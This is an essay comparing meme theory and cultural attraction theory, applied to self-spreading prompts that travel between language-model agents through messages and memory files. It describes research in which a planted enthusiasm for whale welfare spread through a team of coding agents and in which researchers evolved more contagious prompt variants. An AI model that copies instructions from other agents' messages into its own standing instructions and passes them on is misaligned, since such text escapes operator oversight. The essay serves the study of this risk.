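# Cultural attraction and replication as models of how prompts spread between language models

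## The dispute over how ideas spread, and where prompts come in

Cultural attraction theory and meme theory are two accounts of how ideas, stories and habits spread through a population while staying recognisable. Meme theory, which the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed in 1976, holds that an idea spreads because people copy it. Cultural attraction theory, which grew out of the French anthropologist Dan Sperber's work in the 1980s and 1990s, holds that people seldom copy ideas in any strict sense. Each person rebuilds the idea they receive, and it stays recognisable because people tend to rebuild it in similar ways. The dispute was originally about humans, but it now also bears on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models increasingly send text to one another, and some texts lead the model that reads them to pass them on.

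A self-spreading prompt is a text that leads a model reading it to produce output that carries the text, or its message, to another model. The model that reads the prompt and may pass it on is called the host model. Whether the text spreads by being copied or by being rebuilt is in dispute, so the term "self-spreading" covers both.

### How one model's output becomes another's input

A language model is a program that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again. A 300-word reply takes about 400 rounds. The prompt is the text that someone gives the model to work from. The context is everything the model can take into account in a given round: the prompt, any standing instructions from the operator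 (the system prompt), the conversation so far, files that the software has loaded, and the model's own output up to that point. Besides the context, the model has only the general knowledge and habits of phrasing it learned from a very large body of text during training.

An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. When the model outputs a command in an agreed format, ordinary software carries it out, for example by reading a file, running code or sending a message, and puts the result back into the model's context. When one agent writes to another, the software copies part of the sender's output into the receiver's context, alongside the receiver's own instructions. Each transfer from one agent to another is a hop.

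Prompts can also spread more slowly, through files. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built two test beds for self-spreading prompts. In one, six agents share a programming job and can message each other throughout. In the other, agents meet in pairs, exchange a few messages and then lose their context. Only the agent's files carry over, and the software inserts one of them into the agent's system prompt at the start of each session. If an agent copies a sentence from another agent's message into that file, the sentence becomes part of its standing instructions in the next session. Similar arrangements exist outside the laboratory. According to the same paper, Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had tens of thousands of agents interacting at its peak.

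### Copied or rebuilt

The word "meme" comes from Dawkins (1976), in *Memes*, a chapter of his book *The Selfish Gene*. He argued that genes are special because they are replicators, entities that are copied and whose copies inherit any changes. He was willing to bet that all life anywhere evolves through the differential survival of replicators, and he thought human culture had produced a new kind. In his account, tunes, catch-phrases, fashions in clothes and ways of making pots spread from brain to brain by imitation, in a broad sense of the word, and the ones that last, multiply quickly and are copied accurately become common. He admitted to being on "shaky ground" about accuracy, because a scientist who passes on an idea usually alters it, as he had altered the ideas of the biologist Robert Trivers in the same book. He responded by defining the meme as the part that stays the same. For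 example, people who understand Darwin's theory all express it differently, but the meme is only the core they share, so by definition it excludes those differences.

Sperber first proposed his alternative, an "epidemiology of representations", in a lecture printed as Sperber (1985), in *Anthropology and psychology*. Epidemiology here means the study of how anything, good or bad, becomes common or rare in a population. His later talk, Sperber (2005), in *An Epidemiology of Representations*, gives the reasoning most plainly. He said that communication is "not a xerox machine copying contents from one mind to another". A speaker's words do not contain the whole thought, so the listener works out a thought by using the words as evidence, together with background knowledge and the situation. Imitation works in much the same way. Someone who watches a cook make a soufflé wants to make a good soufflé,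 not to reproduce every gesture or the sunken middle. A dish or a story stays stable because the results of this rebuilding tend to gather around certain forms, which Sperber calls attractors. He accepts that exact copying happens, but Sperber (1996), in *Author’s presentation of Explaining Culture*, treats it as a limiting case in which there is zero transformation.

Dawkins and Sperber both accept that ideas change as they pass from person to person. Dawkins treats the changes as mutations, or errors in a process that normally copies. Sperber holds that receivers were not trying to copy in the first place, so the changes are a normal part of how ideas spread. The dispute has since narrowed. In *Cultural Attractors*, Claidière and Sperber (2024) report general agreement that selection among variants and attraction can both shape culture, and say the remaining disagreement is over how much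 each contributes and how they fit together.

### A message about a whale

An agent might receive a message saying that the heart of a diving blue whale can slow to two beats a minute, and asking it to save the fact and pass it on to the next agent. This harmless message is invented, but something like it has spread through a real team of agents. In one run that Papadopoulos and colleagues describe, an agent with a planted enthusiasm for whale welfare wrote to a group of coding agents, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. The researchers reproduce memory files from such agents, including one with a reflection on translating sperm whale clicks and another with a plan to turn the team's software into a hub for whale research.

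Suppose first that software does all the copying, storing the message in a shared memory and pasting the same characters into each agent's context in turn. Papadopoulos and colleagues describe some earlier self-spreading prompts as working in roughly this way, with the architecture rather than the agent copying the message. After ten hops the message is identical, including any mistake in the first version, such as "twelve beats". Both theories easily account for this, Dawkins's as replication and Sperber's as the limiting case.

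Now suppose each agent retells the message. The agent reads it, saves a note in its own words, loses its context, and in its next session writes a fresh message from the note. The predictions now differ. On the plain reading of meme theory, each retelling is a copy with some chance of error, and later agents copy the errors too. If each retelling has a 90% chance of keeping the figure of two beats, and a lost figure never returns, then after ten retellings only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of such chains still have it. The chains also drift apart because each accumulates different errors, and whatever survives in the tenth message was inherited from the first.

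Attraction theory adds a repair mechanism. A host model trained on text about whales may put the figure back when a message arrives without it. If it does so half the time, the share s of messages that carry the figure settles where losses and repairs balance, at s = 0.9s + 0.5(1 − s), or about 83%. Chains that began without the figure also end up at 83%. These rates are made up, but the pattern does not depend on them much. Models cannot restore a detail that training could not supply, such as a nickname for the whale, so it disappears as fast as before. On this account, the tenth message mostly reflects what the models were already disposed to write about whales, and two chains that started from quite different messages may end with similar ones.

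Dawkins's definition of the meme makes the two theories somewhat harder to compare. If every tenth message still says that whale hearts slow down on a dive, he can say that the core came through intact and that the wording never mattered. But attraction theory also predicts an intact core, so finding one doesn't show which theory is right. That depends on where the core came from. Sperber argued in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) that a string of very similar items, each causing the next, may still not involve the kind of inheritance that memes require. Telling the cases apart requires testing what the new item took from the old one.

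The question is more open for language models than for people. Few people could repeat a page of text after hearing it once. A model with the page in its context can often reproduce it token by token, but it can also paraphrase, and a small change in the request may switch it from one to the other. Two studies that apply attraction theory to language models focus more on paraphrase. *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) has agents exchange stories over a network, and justifies using models to simulate culture on the grounds that they are expected to transform what they transmit in realistic ways. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) looks in chains of models for attractors, defined as the equilibria that repeated rewriting may approach.

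### What natural selection needs

Nothing so far says whether the whale message could get better at spreading, hop after hop, with nobody designing the improvement. In biology that kind of improvement comes from natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin set out the conditions for it in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls perhaps the most commonly cited summary. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, names three principles:

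1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ.
2. Differences in reproduction: some variants leave more offspring than others.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations.

For the whale message, this would mean that short and long versions both circulate, agents pass on the short ones more often, and messages descended from short versions tend to be short too, so they also tend to spread well.

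None of the three principles mentions copying. Lewontin himself pointed out that they specify only a correlation, not a mechanism of inheritance, and that a population would evolve just as well if the correlation came from culture. In one of his examples, based on the biochemist Alexander Oparin's picture of the origin of life, droplets of large molecules took in material, grew and broke apart. Droplets of some compositions grew faster or held together better than others, and those compositions would have spread even though nothing in the droplets copied a sequence.

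But selection does need the correlation between a message and the ones it produces, and rebuilding can weaken it. With the made-up rates above, a message that contains the figure of two beats has a 90% chance of producing another that contains it, against 50% for a message that lacks it. That gap of 40 percentage points shrinks to 16 after a second hop and almost to zero after ten. If the figure made messages spread better, selection could act on it at each hop, but a lineage would soon lose the advantage.

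### Two questions that are easy to run together

The dispute involves two separate questions. The first is whether replication or cultural attraction describes what happens in a single step, when a model passes on a prompt. The answer may well differ between a pasted message and a retold one, or between one host model and another. The second is whether reconstruction, where it happens, rules out cumulative adaptation, meaning improvement that builds up over many rounds of selection, each starting from what earlier rounds kept.

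Critics of Darwinian models of culture have tended to treat evidence against accurate copying as evidence against selection. Henrich and Boyd (2002), replying to these critics, summarize the argument made by Sperber and the anthropologists Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer that, because ideas are rarely replicated accurately and inference transforms them as they spread, processes like mutation must shape culture more than processes like selection do. This conclusion does not follow without further argument about how strong each force is. In *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) treat culture as a population of items of different types, which may become more or less common. They call models of such populations evolutionary. Selectional models are a subset of these, and replicative models are a subset of selectional ones. A process can therefore involve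 selection without replication, and they say that attraction is selectional under certain circumstances. Finding that models rebuild prompts would therefore not, on its own, show that prompts cannot adapt.

Adaptation does not always need selection among the items themselves. *Cultural Selection*, a short book from Cambridge University Press, argues that cultural selection is not necessary to explain why practices become better suited to their uses, and gives much of the credit to human agency. People notice what works and deliberately change their practices. A person or another model could change a prompt in the same way.

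The answer affects how worried people should be about self-spreading prompts. Papadopoulos and colleagues judge them a real but currently limited risk, and add that larger and more capable systems of agents would give virulent strains more opportunity to evolve. In their experiments, the improvement came from outside the spreading population, with the researchers scoring candidate prompts and a language model writing new variants of the best ones. If reconstruction wipes out small gains between agents, an effective self-spreading prompt will usually need a person or program to do this scoring and rewriting. If small gains survive, a large enough population of agents could develop an effective prompt without that outside work.

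## What has to happen for a transmission to count as copying

An agent that retells the whale message produces a text much like the one it read. Whether the new text counts as a copy depends on the criteria for copying, and proponents of memes did not all use the same ones.

Dawkins held that memes succeed through the same three properties as the earliest self-copying molecules: longevity, fecundity (how quickly a copy gives rise to more copies) and copying-fidelity. He thought the lifespan of any single copy of a meme mattered little. The copy of "Auld Lang Syne" in his head would last only until he died, but the tune would survive in printed songbooks and other people's memories. He thought fecundity mattered more, and suggested measuring a scientific idea's fecundity roughly by counting how often other scientists refer to it. He was least sure that memes had copying-fidelity.

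In *The Selfish Meme* (TIME, 1999), an essay adapted from his foreword to a book by the psychologist Susan Blackmore, Richard Dawkins defined a replicator as any unit that is copied, with occasional errors, and that has some influence over its own chances of being copied. The requirement of influence seems to exclude a file that a nightly backup copies regardless of its contents.

The philosopher of biology David Hull distinguished two roles that the word "meme" tends to blur. A replicator passes on its structure through copying. An interactor deals with its surroundings as a unit, and its success or failure determines which replicators leave more copies. In biology, genes are the replicators and whole organisms are usually the interactors. In the whale case, the stored sentence would be the replicator, if agents do copy it. The interactor would be something like the message as an agent reads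 it and acts on it, since that determines whether the agent saves the sentence or ignores it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett generalized the case for memes in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) by treating natural selection as an algorithm, a procedure that gives the same kind of result whatever material it runs on. Blackmore's essay *The Power of the Meme Meme* applies this to culture, arguing that if memes are replicators, they will evolve. In *The Meme Machine*, Blackmore (1999) argued that the capacity to imitate is what makes humans different, and that ideas, stories and tunes passed on by imitation are replicators just as genes are.

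However, she used "imitate" so broadly that it covers remembering the gist of a friend's story and passing it on. In *Common misunderstandings of memes (and genes)*, Gil-White (2005) complained that this empties the word of meaning. He quotes her as writing that memes exist "by definition" so long as people imitate one another and some kind of information passes between them, whereas he takes replication to mean perfect copying. His complaint seems fair, because on the broad usage an agent that kept only the topic of the whale message would still have imitated it, and no experiment could show otherwise.

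### The drawing and the paper boat

Blackmore offered a more useful distinction, between copying a product and copying the instructions for making it. Someone who tastes a soup and tries to cook one like it is copying the product, while someone who follows the recipe is copying the instructions. If the original cook accidentally added too much salt, people working from the taste will reproduce the mistake, but people working from the recipe will not. Only people working from the recipe will reproduce a misprint in it.

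Dawkins illustrated the distinction in his foreword with a paper boat. He recalls in the TIME essay that when he was about nine, his father taught him to fold a square of paper into a Chinese junk, a kind of sailing ship. The paper passed through several recognisable stages, including a catamaran, a cupboard with doors and a picture in a frame. He taught his friends at boarding school, and the skill spread through the school like measles. His father had learned it at the same school 25 years earlier, in a craze the matron started.

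The foreword then describes two games. In one, a child copies a drawing of a junk, the next child copies that child's drawing, and so on down a line. In the other, each child teaches the next to fold the junk. Dawkins expected the drawings to drift until they no longer looked much like the original, because each child would copy the previous child's mistakes. He expected some lines of folders to fail when a child forgot a step, but in the others the last junk should be about as good as the first. If a child folds the corners slightly off centre, the next child sees that they are supposed to meet in the middle and folds them there. Dawkins called instructions of this kind self-normalising, meaning that they are passed on unchanged even when a child carries them out imperfectly.

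This was his best answer to the worry about fidelity. It showed how people could pass on something constant even if every performance differed.

Texts do not fit neatly into the distinction between copying a product and copying instructions. A message that asks the reader to save a fact and pass it on is both a product of the agent that wrote it and a set of instructions for the next agent. An error in its wording can therefore reach every later reader, and it disappears only if one of them recognises it as an error.

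### Where the resemblance comes from

Sperber's objection concerns the moment at which the child sees that the corners are supposed to meet. In *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* he set three minimal conditions for one thing, B, to be a replication of another, A. *Comments on "An objection to the memetic approach of culture"* (2010), a blog post defending memes, quotes them word for word. In paraphrase:

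1. A must cause B, together with background conditions.
2. B must resemble A in the relevant respects.
3. The process that produces B must get the information that makes B resemble A from A itself.

Most of the argument is about the third condition. A phone app that identifies music roughly illustrates what it rules out. The app records a few bars of a song through the noise of a café, finds the song in a catalogue and plays the studio recording. The café's music caused the playback, and the two sound alike, but the café's music supplied only enough information to identify the song. Picking one song out of 100 million takes about 27 yes-or-no choices, while specifying the recording itself takes tens of millions. Nearly everything that makes the playback resemble the café's music was already in the catalogue. If the café's speaker distorted a note, the playback would not reproduce the distortion.

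Sperber's own example was contagious laughter. When one person hears another laugh and laughs too, the first laugh causes the second and the two are much alike, so the first two conditions hold. But the second person did not learn how to laugh from the first. People can already laugh, and the sound only triggers it. Laughter can therefore spread through a room, with each laugh resembling the one before, without anyone copying anything in Sperber's sense.

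Sperber also contrasted a meaningless scribble with a five-pointed star, which the cognitive scientist Thom Scott-Phillips later took up in an experiment with drawings. People who draw the scribble from memory do badly, and copies of their copies are worse still. They reproduce the star well, even over many steps. If the first star is lopsided, some of the later ones may be more regular. Sperber's explanation is that people recognise a star and then draw the star they already know. The star therefore fails the third condition even though it seems to be transmitted successfully, while the irregular line of the scribble, which does depend on the original, is transmitted worst.

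On this view, Dawkins's paper boat belongs with the star. A child who straightens a crooked fold is using an idea of a sensible fold that did not come from the crooked one. In Sperber's words, the information in the stimulus "is complemented with information already in the system". Dawkins offered this self-normalising as evidence of accurate copying, but Sperber took it as evidence of a process other than copying.

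Gil-White thinks that Sperber dismisses this kind of inference too quickly. His example is people learning a tennis serve from a player called Bob. Bob never hits quite the same serve twice, so learners have no single performance to reproduce. They have to work out the serve that Bob is aiming for and try to copy that. Sperber had called the notion of an ideal behind the performances Platonist, arguing that formal properties cannot cause anything. But a learner's guess about what Bob is aiming for is a state of the learner's mind, so it can cause a serve. To meet the third condition, the guess has to depend on Bob. If Bob adopted a different serve, learners who then aimed for the new one would be getting the relevant information from him, even though they had to infer what he was aiming for, while learners who kept producing the serve that came naturally to them would not.

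### Whether correcting an item is part of copying it

Dennett and McKay give the fullest reply to Sperber on norms in *From Typo to Thinko* (2006). They accept that receivers add information, and argue that accurate copying depends on it. *The Memetic Mind, Not* (2013), a critical blog post, quotes their chapter at length, including its central example. Tommy writes "SePERaTE" on a blackboard. Billy copies it as "seperate", in lower case but with the spelling mistake. Molly writes "separate". Sally sees the phrase "separate butt equal" and writes "separate but equal", even though every word in the original is in the dictionary. A cook copying out a recipe that says to beat the yolks until they form stiff white cones would change "yolks" to "whites".

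All of these people correct what they see towards a norm, and the norms range from the shapes of letters to knowledge of eggs. If Billy didn't know the shapes of letters, he could only reproduce Tommy's chalk marks as he would a scribble. He gets the word right because he has a stock of standard letters, and a rough mark is enough to trigger each one. Dennett and McKay say the same holds for DNA. The cell's machinery recognises four types of base and ignores the peculiarities of individual molecules. If a process could not count as copying when the receiver supplies information, genes would not be replicators either.

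Dennett (2020), in *Comment on "Can memes explain the birth of comprehension?"*, similarly argues that speakers correct the sounds they hear towards the standard sounds of their language, which lets them pass on messages that they only half understand, or do not understand at all. This is hard to reconcile with the view that correction always replaces the message with the receiver's own ideas, because someone who repeats a sentence without understanding it cannot have worked out its content from background knowledge.

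The comparison with DNA supports Dennett and McKay less well higher up the scale. A cell supplies the four kinds of base, but the old strand determines which base goes where, and repair enzymes correct mistakes by checking against the original, as Dennett and McKay point out. Molly instead checks against her memory of English spelling, and where Tommy's version differs, she uses her own. *The Memetic Mind, Not* makes the related objection that the chapter's biological examples don't distinguish copying DNA (putting the right base in the right place) from building and running a body (making an enzyme or fighting off an infection).

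The third condition is easier to apply to one property at a time, because asking whether the whole word "was copied" hides the differences between its properties. Billy's lower-case letters come from Billy, so he has not copied Tommy's capitals. His misspelling does seem to come from Tommy, so he has copied that. Molly has copied the choice of word but supplied the spelling herself. Dennett and McKay are therefore right that recognising standard letters is compatible with copying, since the order of the letters can still come from the original. Sperber is also right that Molly did not inherit her corrected spelling from the blackboard.

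The 2010 blog post gives another argument that the star is copied. Even if people don't copy the star in front of them, they must once have seen their first star, and today's drawing is a copy of that one. This may be true, but it makes the first star the ancestor. A lopsided arm on the star in front of them still has no effect on what they draw, so an improvement to that star would be lost in the same way. The post makes a stronger point about scribbles. People asked to copy one usually get some features right, such as drawing a dark line on a light surface, and those features may satisfy the third condition even when the shape does not. The post also argues that grammar qualifies. Sperber's view is that children infer rules of grammar that no one has stated to them, partly through an inborn readiness to learn them. The post replies that a child's rule still resembles the rule other speakers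 follow because of what those speakers said. This is plausible for rules that differ between languages, since a baby brought up in Japan learns Japanese grammar, but less plausible for any feature that children would produce whatever they heard.

Both sides accept that receivers contribute something, but they still disagree about how much of an item has to come from its predecessor. In *More Memetic Misunderstandings*, Tyler quotes Sperber's demand that memeticists show cultural items inheriting "all or nearly all their relevant properties" from the items they replicate, and calls it a straw man. He gives the example of a man who hears a joke and retells it, adding his own laugh at the end. Tyler argues that the man inherits the idea of laughing at that point but not the particular sound of the laugh. He compares this to DNA not passing on hairstyles, which he doesn't consider a problem for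 genetics.

That position is consistent, but if memes are only whatever happens to be passed on, meme theory cannot be wrong about any particular case and may have little to explain. Suppose agents take the subject of whales from a message and fill in everything else from their training. Tyler could say that the meme was the subject of whales, but explaining why the messages read as they do would still require studying the training.

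People can also disagree about which respects are "relevant" in Sperber's second condition. Dennett and McKay ask whether he is looking at the right level of detail. A faithful paraphrase is as good as a transcript for finding out whether a warning got through, but the wording is the relevant respect for finding out whether a small change in wording could spread.

### Changing a detail on purpose

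One way to test the third condition is to change only one arbitrary detail of the original and see whether the change appears in the descendants. It should appear if the receivers took the detail from the original. If they supplied the detail themselves, their versions should be the same as before.

In the whale message, the experimenter could change two heartbeats a minute to six. Suppose 100 agents receive the original and another 100 receive the altered version. The figures below are invented.

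| Figure in the message received | Retellings with "two" | Retellings with "six" | Retellings with no figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 88 | 1 | 11 |
| Six | 25 | 60 | 15 |

The apparently excellent copying in the top row may not be copying, because an agent that already knew about whales would also write "two". The altered message distinguishes the two cases. Sixty agents that read it wrote "six", compared with one that had not read it, so the change in the message accounts for about 59 of the 60. The 25 agents that changed "six" back to "two" were relying on something other than the message. This comparison is closely related to the 40-point gap in the earlier whale example.

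A rare misspelling would be better evidence of copying than Tommy's "seperate", which is so common that Billy might have produced it unaided. A comparison group that had seen the correct spelling would show how often people make the mistake anyway. Similarly, giving one arm of the star an odd kink would test whether people took anything from the drawing beyond the name of the shape. Replacing the star with a hexagon would not test this, because people recognise hexagons too and would draw good ones from their own knowledge.

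A detail can also be so strange that receivers remove it on purpose. An agent is more likely to correct a resting heart rate of 9,000 beats a minute than one of six, and an agent that makes this correction might have copied a plausible figure faithfully. An invented nickname for the whale, which training could not supply, avoids this problem, but an agent might easily leave it out as unimportant. Its absence would show that the agent edits what it passes on, but not where the rest of the message came from. It makes sense to try several details and report the result for each.

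Copying can sometimes be inferred without an experiment. Tyler points out that several teams designing a keyboard from scratch would each arrive at a different layout, so the presence of QWERTY on so many keyboards is good evidence of inheritance. Dawkins's TIME essay describes a student of his who responded to hard questions by screwing her eyes shut, jerking her head down to her chest and freezing for up to half a minute before she answered. When Dawkins imitated her after dinner, a philosopher immediately recognised the mannerism as Wittgenstein's. Both of the student's parents were professional philosophers and devoted followers of Wittgenstein. The inference works because so few people would develop that combination of movements independently, which is not true of a common habit such as frowning at hard questions.

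Cases like these depend on someone noticing an oddity afterwards, and there is usually no record of what would have happened without it. With a language model, an experimenter can make that comparison by rerunning the same context as many times as needed with only one word changed. This can't be done with a human listener, who would remember the first version.

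## How ideas that are rebuilt each time can stay stable

When people redraw a five-pointed star one after another, each takes very little from the particular star in front of them, yet the last person still draws a star. Scott-Phillips (2017), in *A simple (experimental) demonstration that cultural evolution is not replicative, but reconstructive*, argues that if people copy, explaining this stability means explaining how they copy so accurately, whereas if they rebuild, it means explaining why they find some forms easy to produce again and others hard.

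### Changes that lean one way

Claidière and colleagues use the example of a child learning the word "red". The child first has to infer what the word refers to, since a speaker who points at a red cup might mean the cup or its shape. She then has to work out how to classify every shade between pink and brown, which a few examples can't settle. For this she relies heavily on her colour vision. Human vision makes one shade of red stand out, and she tends to take that shade as typical even if the examples she saw were slightly different.

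The next child learns from her and has much the same colour vision, so any correction goes in the same direction. If each learner closed half the gap, a typical red that began eight steps too brown would be one step off after three learners. Random errors would instead scatter people's reds more widely over time. The shade that the corrections move towards is the attractor. Colour vision doesn't correct the meanings of words such as "crimson" and "indigo" in this way, so people interpret them more individually, except where something in their surroundings, such as indigo-dyed cloth, gives everyone the same example.

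A population can also keep a form stable by averaging. If a learner listens to three people, mishears each 10% of the time, and adopts whatever most of them seemed to say, she goes wrong only about 3% of the time. Claidière and colleagues point out that such averaging doesn't favour any particular content. It would preserve an odd form just as well as a familiar one, whereas attraction turns odd forms into familiar ones.

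### Causes in the mind and in the surroundings

An attractor is a statistical pattern, which Claidière and colleagues explain by "factors of attraction", the causes that make changes tend in one direction. Some of these causes are psychological, such as colour vision or the limits of memory. Morin (2016), in *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, adds that people pass on culture largely through argument, communication and selective trust, whose function may not be faithful copying.

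Other causes lie in the surroundings. Claidière and Sperber give the example of dry stone walls, which people build without mortar. Each stone is a new problem, so an apprentice can't simply copy where the teacher put the last one. But gravity is the same everywhere and a badly placed stone falls, so builders who have never met end up with similar techniques.

Psychological and environmental causes often work together. Colour vision helps keep colour words similar across languages, but the amount of ultraviolet light and the nearness of large bodies of water may also affect whether a language has separate words for blue and green or one word for both. The colour words a language already has make a new one easier or harder to learn. Many of these causes are local, and an attractor can move or disappear when they change.

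Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, separates motives as a third group of causes. His example, taken from Morin, is the Manchu haircut, a shaved head with a tight braid at the back, which the Qing dynasty made compulsory for the emperor's subjects on pain of death. The threat explains why people wore the braid, but it need not have changed how they learned to make one, since they could have copied it exactly. If a threat like this counts as a factor of attraction, the theory covers much more than rebuilding.

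### A tale with three tasks or four

In the whale example, losses and repairs balanced at the same share whatever the starting point. A second made-up example shows how quickly a population reaches such a balance and what happens to individual lines of retelling along the way. Suppose a folktale circulates in two versions, one with three tasks for the hero and one with four. Tellers know many other tales in which things come in threes, so a teller who heard four tasks has a 0.3 chance of telling three, while a teller who heard three has only a 0.05 chance of telling four. Every telling of either version leads to exactly one retelling, so selection plays no part.

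Let s be the share of tellings that have three tasks. After one hop, the new share is

s′ = 0.95s + 0.3(1 − s).

Losses and gains balance at s = 0.3/0.35, or about 86%:

| Hops | Share with three tasks, if all began with four | Share with three tasks, if all began with three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 30% | 95% |
| 2 | 50% | 92% |
| 5 | 76% | 87% |
| 10 | 85% | 86% |
| 20 | 86% | 86% |

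Individual lines of retelling keep switching between three tasks and four, but the population looks stable because the switches cancel out. Among 1,000 lines at the 86% level, about 43 switch from three tasks to four at each hop, and about 43 others switch from four to three. A line keeps four tasks for about three hops on average, compared with 20 hops for three tasks.

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) derives the same formula for a chain of learners who choose between two languages. The final share of a language is the probability of switching to it, divided by the sum of the probabilities of switching to it and away from it. The distance from the final share shrinks at each hop by a constant factor, here 1 − 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.65. If tellers were more careful and the two probabilities fell to 0.03 and 0.005, the tale's final share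 would still be 86%, but reaching it would take about twelve times as many hops. The share stays where it began only when both probabilities are zero, as with perfect copying.

As a result, no one who comes across the tale late can tell from a share of 86% which version came first.

### How much accuracy attraction needs

Sperber's own model, from 1996, arranged 100 possible forms in a ten-by-ten grid. Each item produced one descendant in a neighbouring cell and then disappeared, so no item ever produced an exact copy of itself. Because moves towards an attractor were more likely than moves away, the items still gathered around the attractors.

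However, Miśta (2018) points out in *The Relationship between the Accuracy of Cultural Transmission and the Strength of Cultural Attractors* that requiring descendants to land next to their parents builds in a good deal of resemblance. Miśta replaced the grid with a continuous ten-by-ten square containing two attractors. Each of 1,000 items produced five possible descendants at random distances from itself, and only one survived, usually one close to an attractor.

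About 39% of items were within one unit of an attractor when descendants landed at most 0.75 units from their parents, but only 17% were when descendants landed between 1.25 and 2.25 units away. Random scattering would put about 6% that close. The second setting is a little unfair, because an item exactly on an attractor has to leave the one-unit circle at the next step. But when Miśta allowed any jump up to 2.25 units, so that items could stay close, the figure rose only to about 20%.

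Attraction can work without exact copying, but large random changes weaken it because they easily throw off an item that has nearly reached an attractor. If a population passes something on fairly accurately, that isn't evidence against attraction, and the accuracy may even be part of why the attraction is strong.

### Selection as a special case

In the folktale example, every telling led to one retelling. Claidière and colleagues drop this restriction by using an evolutionary causal matrix, a square table with a row and a column for every type of item. The number in row X and column Y is the average number of new type Y items that each type X item brings about at the next step. To calculate how many type Y items there will be at that step, one multiplies each number in column Y by the current number of items of that row's type and adds up the results.

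Their main example is the word "data", which English speakers borrowed from Latin. In an imagined community, people say either "dar-ta" or "day-ta":

| | New "dar-ta" | New "day-ta" |
|---|---|---|
| Each "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 |
| Each "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

Each pronunciation brings about five more of its own kind, so the two are equal in that respect. But "day-ta" fits the sounds of English better, and many people who hear "dar-ta" come out with "day-ta". Claidière and colleagues start with one "day-ta" in a thousand utterances. After 40 steps the system has settled at 86% "day-ta" and 14% "dar-ta". (The match with the folktale is a coincidence.)

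The row totals show that one "dar-ta" leads to nine new utterances of the word, while one "day-ta" leads to only 5.1. "Dar-ta" still becomes the rarer pronunciation, because so many of its descendants are "day-ta". Someone who looked only at the final shares might wrongly conclude that "day-ta" became more common by spreading faster.

In replication with selection, nearly all the influence is on the diagonal, from each type to itself. Claidière and colleagues give type A a value of 4, type B a value of 5, and the other two cells 0.001. B takes over because it multiplies faster, while the 0.001s act as a mutation rate that keeps A at about one item in a thousand. The folktale is at the other extreme. Its row for three tasks has 0.95 in the "three" column and 0.05 in the "four" column, and its row for four tasks has 0.3 and 0.7. Each row adds up to exactly 1, so all the change comes from conversion.

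Some matrices show no influence on the diagonal. For example, people who remember a story tell it, and their listeners come to remember it, so memories produce new memories only through tellings. In the paper's example, each person who remembers a tale tells it to six listeners, and a listener needs five hearings to remember it. Each memory therefore leads to 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 new ones, and the tale spreads. An AI agent's messages and memory files can alternate in much the same way.

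A stable outcome can also depend on the starting point. If each item of one type slightly reduces the number of the other type, as when people conform to the majority, whichever type is more common at first tends to replace the other. The folktale's outcome doesn't depend on its starting point because tellers change each version into the other at fixed rates, which doesn't happen in every kind of cultural change.

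Claidière and colleagues present the matrix as a way to sharpen ideas, and its numbers are illustrative. It shows that selection and attraction fit into one framework, but not which matters more in practice, because a defender of selection could read the same table as selection with a high and lopsided mutation rate.

### Learners who already expect something

Griffiths and Kalish show how probabilities like the two assumed in the folktale example can arise from what learners expect. They treat each learner as following Bayes' rule, a formula for updating beliefs. The learner begins with a prior, the probability she gives to each possibility before hearing anything. She combines it with how likely what she hears would be under each possibility to get her posterior, the probability she gives to each possibility afterwards. She then picks one possibility at random in proportion to its posterior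 probability, and what she says becomes the evidence for the next learner.

Suppose listeners expect three tasks rather than four by odds of six to one, a prior of about 86%. Suppose too that 5.5% of tellings come across wrongly, so that the listener hears "four" for "three" or the reverse. When a listener seems to hear "four", she has to compare two explanations:

- The teller really said "four": 1/7 × 0.945 = 0.135.
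- The teller said "three" and she misheard: 6/7 × 0.055 = 0.047.

The probability of the second explanation is 0.047/(0.135 + 0.047), or about 26%, so she will tell the tale with three tasks 26% of the time. When we include the cases where she mishears "four" as "three", the chance that a tale with four tasks turns into one with three is 0.30. The same calculation gives 0.05 for the opposite change. The folktale example used these two probabilities, and the 86% at which the tale settled is the listeners' prior.

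Griffiths and Kalish prove that this happens in general. With any number of possibilities and any amount of evidence, a chain of such learners ends up holding each possibility as often as the prior says. Their informal explanation is that what the first learner heard is a single piece of information, while the prior has its effect again at every step. Formally, if learners already hold each hypothesis h with its prior probability P(h), they produce each piece of data d with the probability P(d) that the next learner would expect. Picking from the posterior then gives back the prior:

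Σ P(h|d) P(d) = P(h), summing over all d.

Clearer evidence slows the chain but doesn't change where it ends up. Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" to cover everything that makes a hypothesis easier or harder to adopt, including memory limits and what the learner has picked up elsewhere, so the prior need not be inborn.

The proof assumes that all learners share the same prior and the same ways of learning and speaking, and that each learns from just one predecessor. If learners have several predecessors, the final mix can also depend on how the population started. If they can check what they hear against the world, the structure of the world also affects the result. The proof further assumes that every possibility can be reached from every other, and that the chain doesn't get stuck in a repeating cycle. A tale fixed in print, which nobody would dare to alter, breaks the first of these two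 conditions because it can't change into another version.

The result also depends on how learners choose between versions. A listener who always picks the most probable version will believe what she hears in the example above, because 26% is less than half. Only mishearings then change the tale, and they are equally likely in both directions, so each version settles at 50%, even though everyone expects three tasks. If mishearings rise above one in seven, she picks three tasks whatever she hears, and the version with four dies out. For learners like her, the result depends on how often they mishear as well as on the prior.

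Experiments with people support the broad prediction. In Kalish (2007), each person in a chain learned a mathematical relation between two quantities from the previous person's responses. The chains moved towards an equilibrium that reflected the learners' biases. According to *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, the learners ended up with simple relations, such as a rising straight line, whatever relation the first person saw. That paper reports a similar convergence in AI systems.

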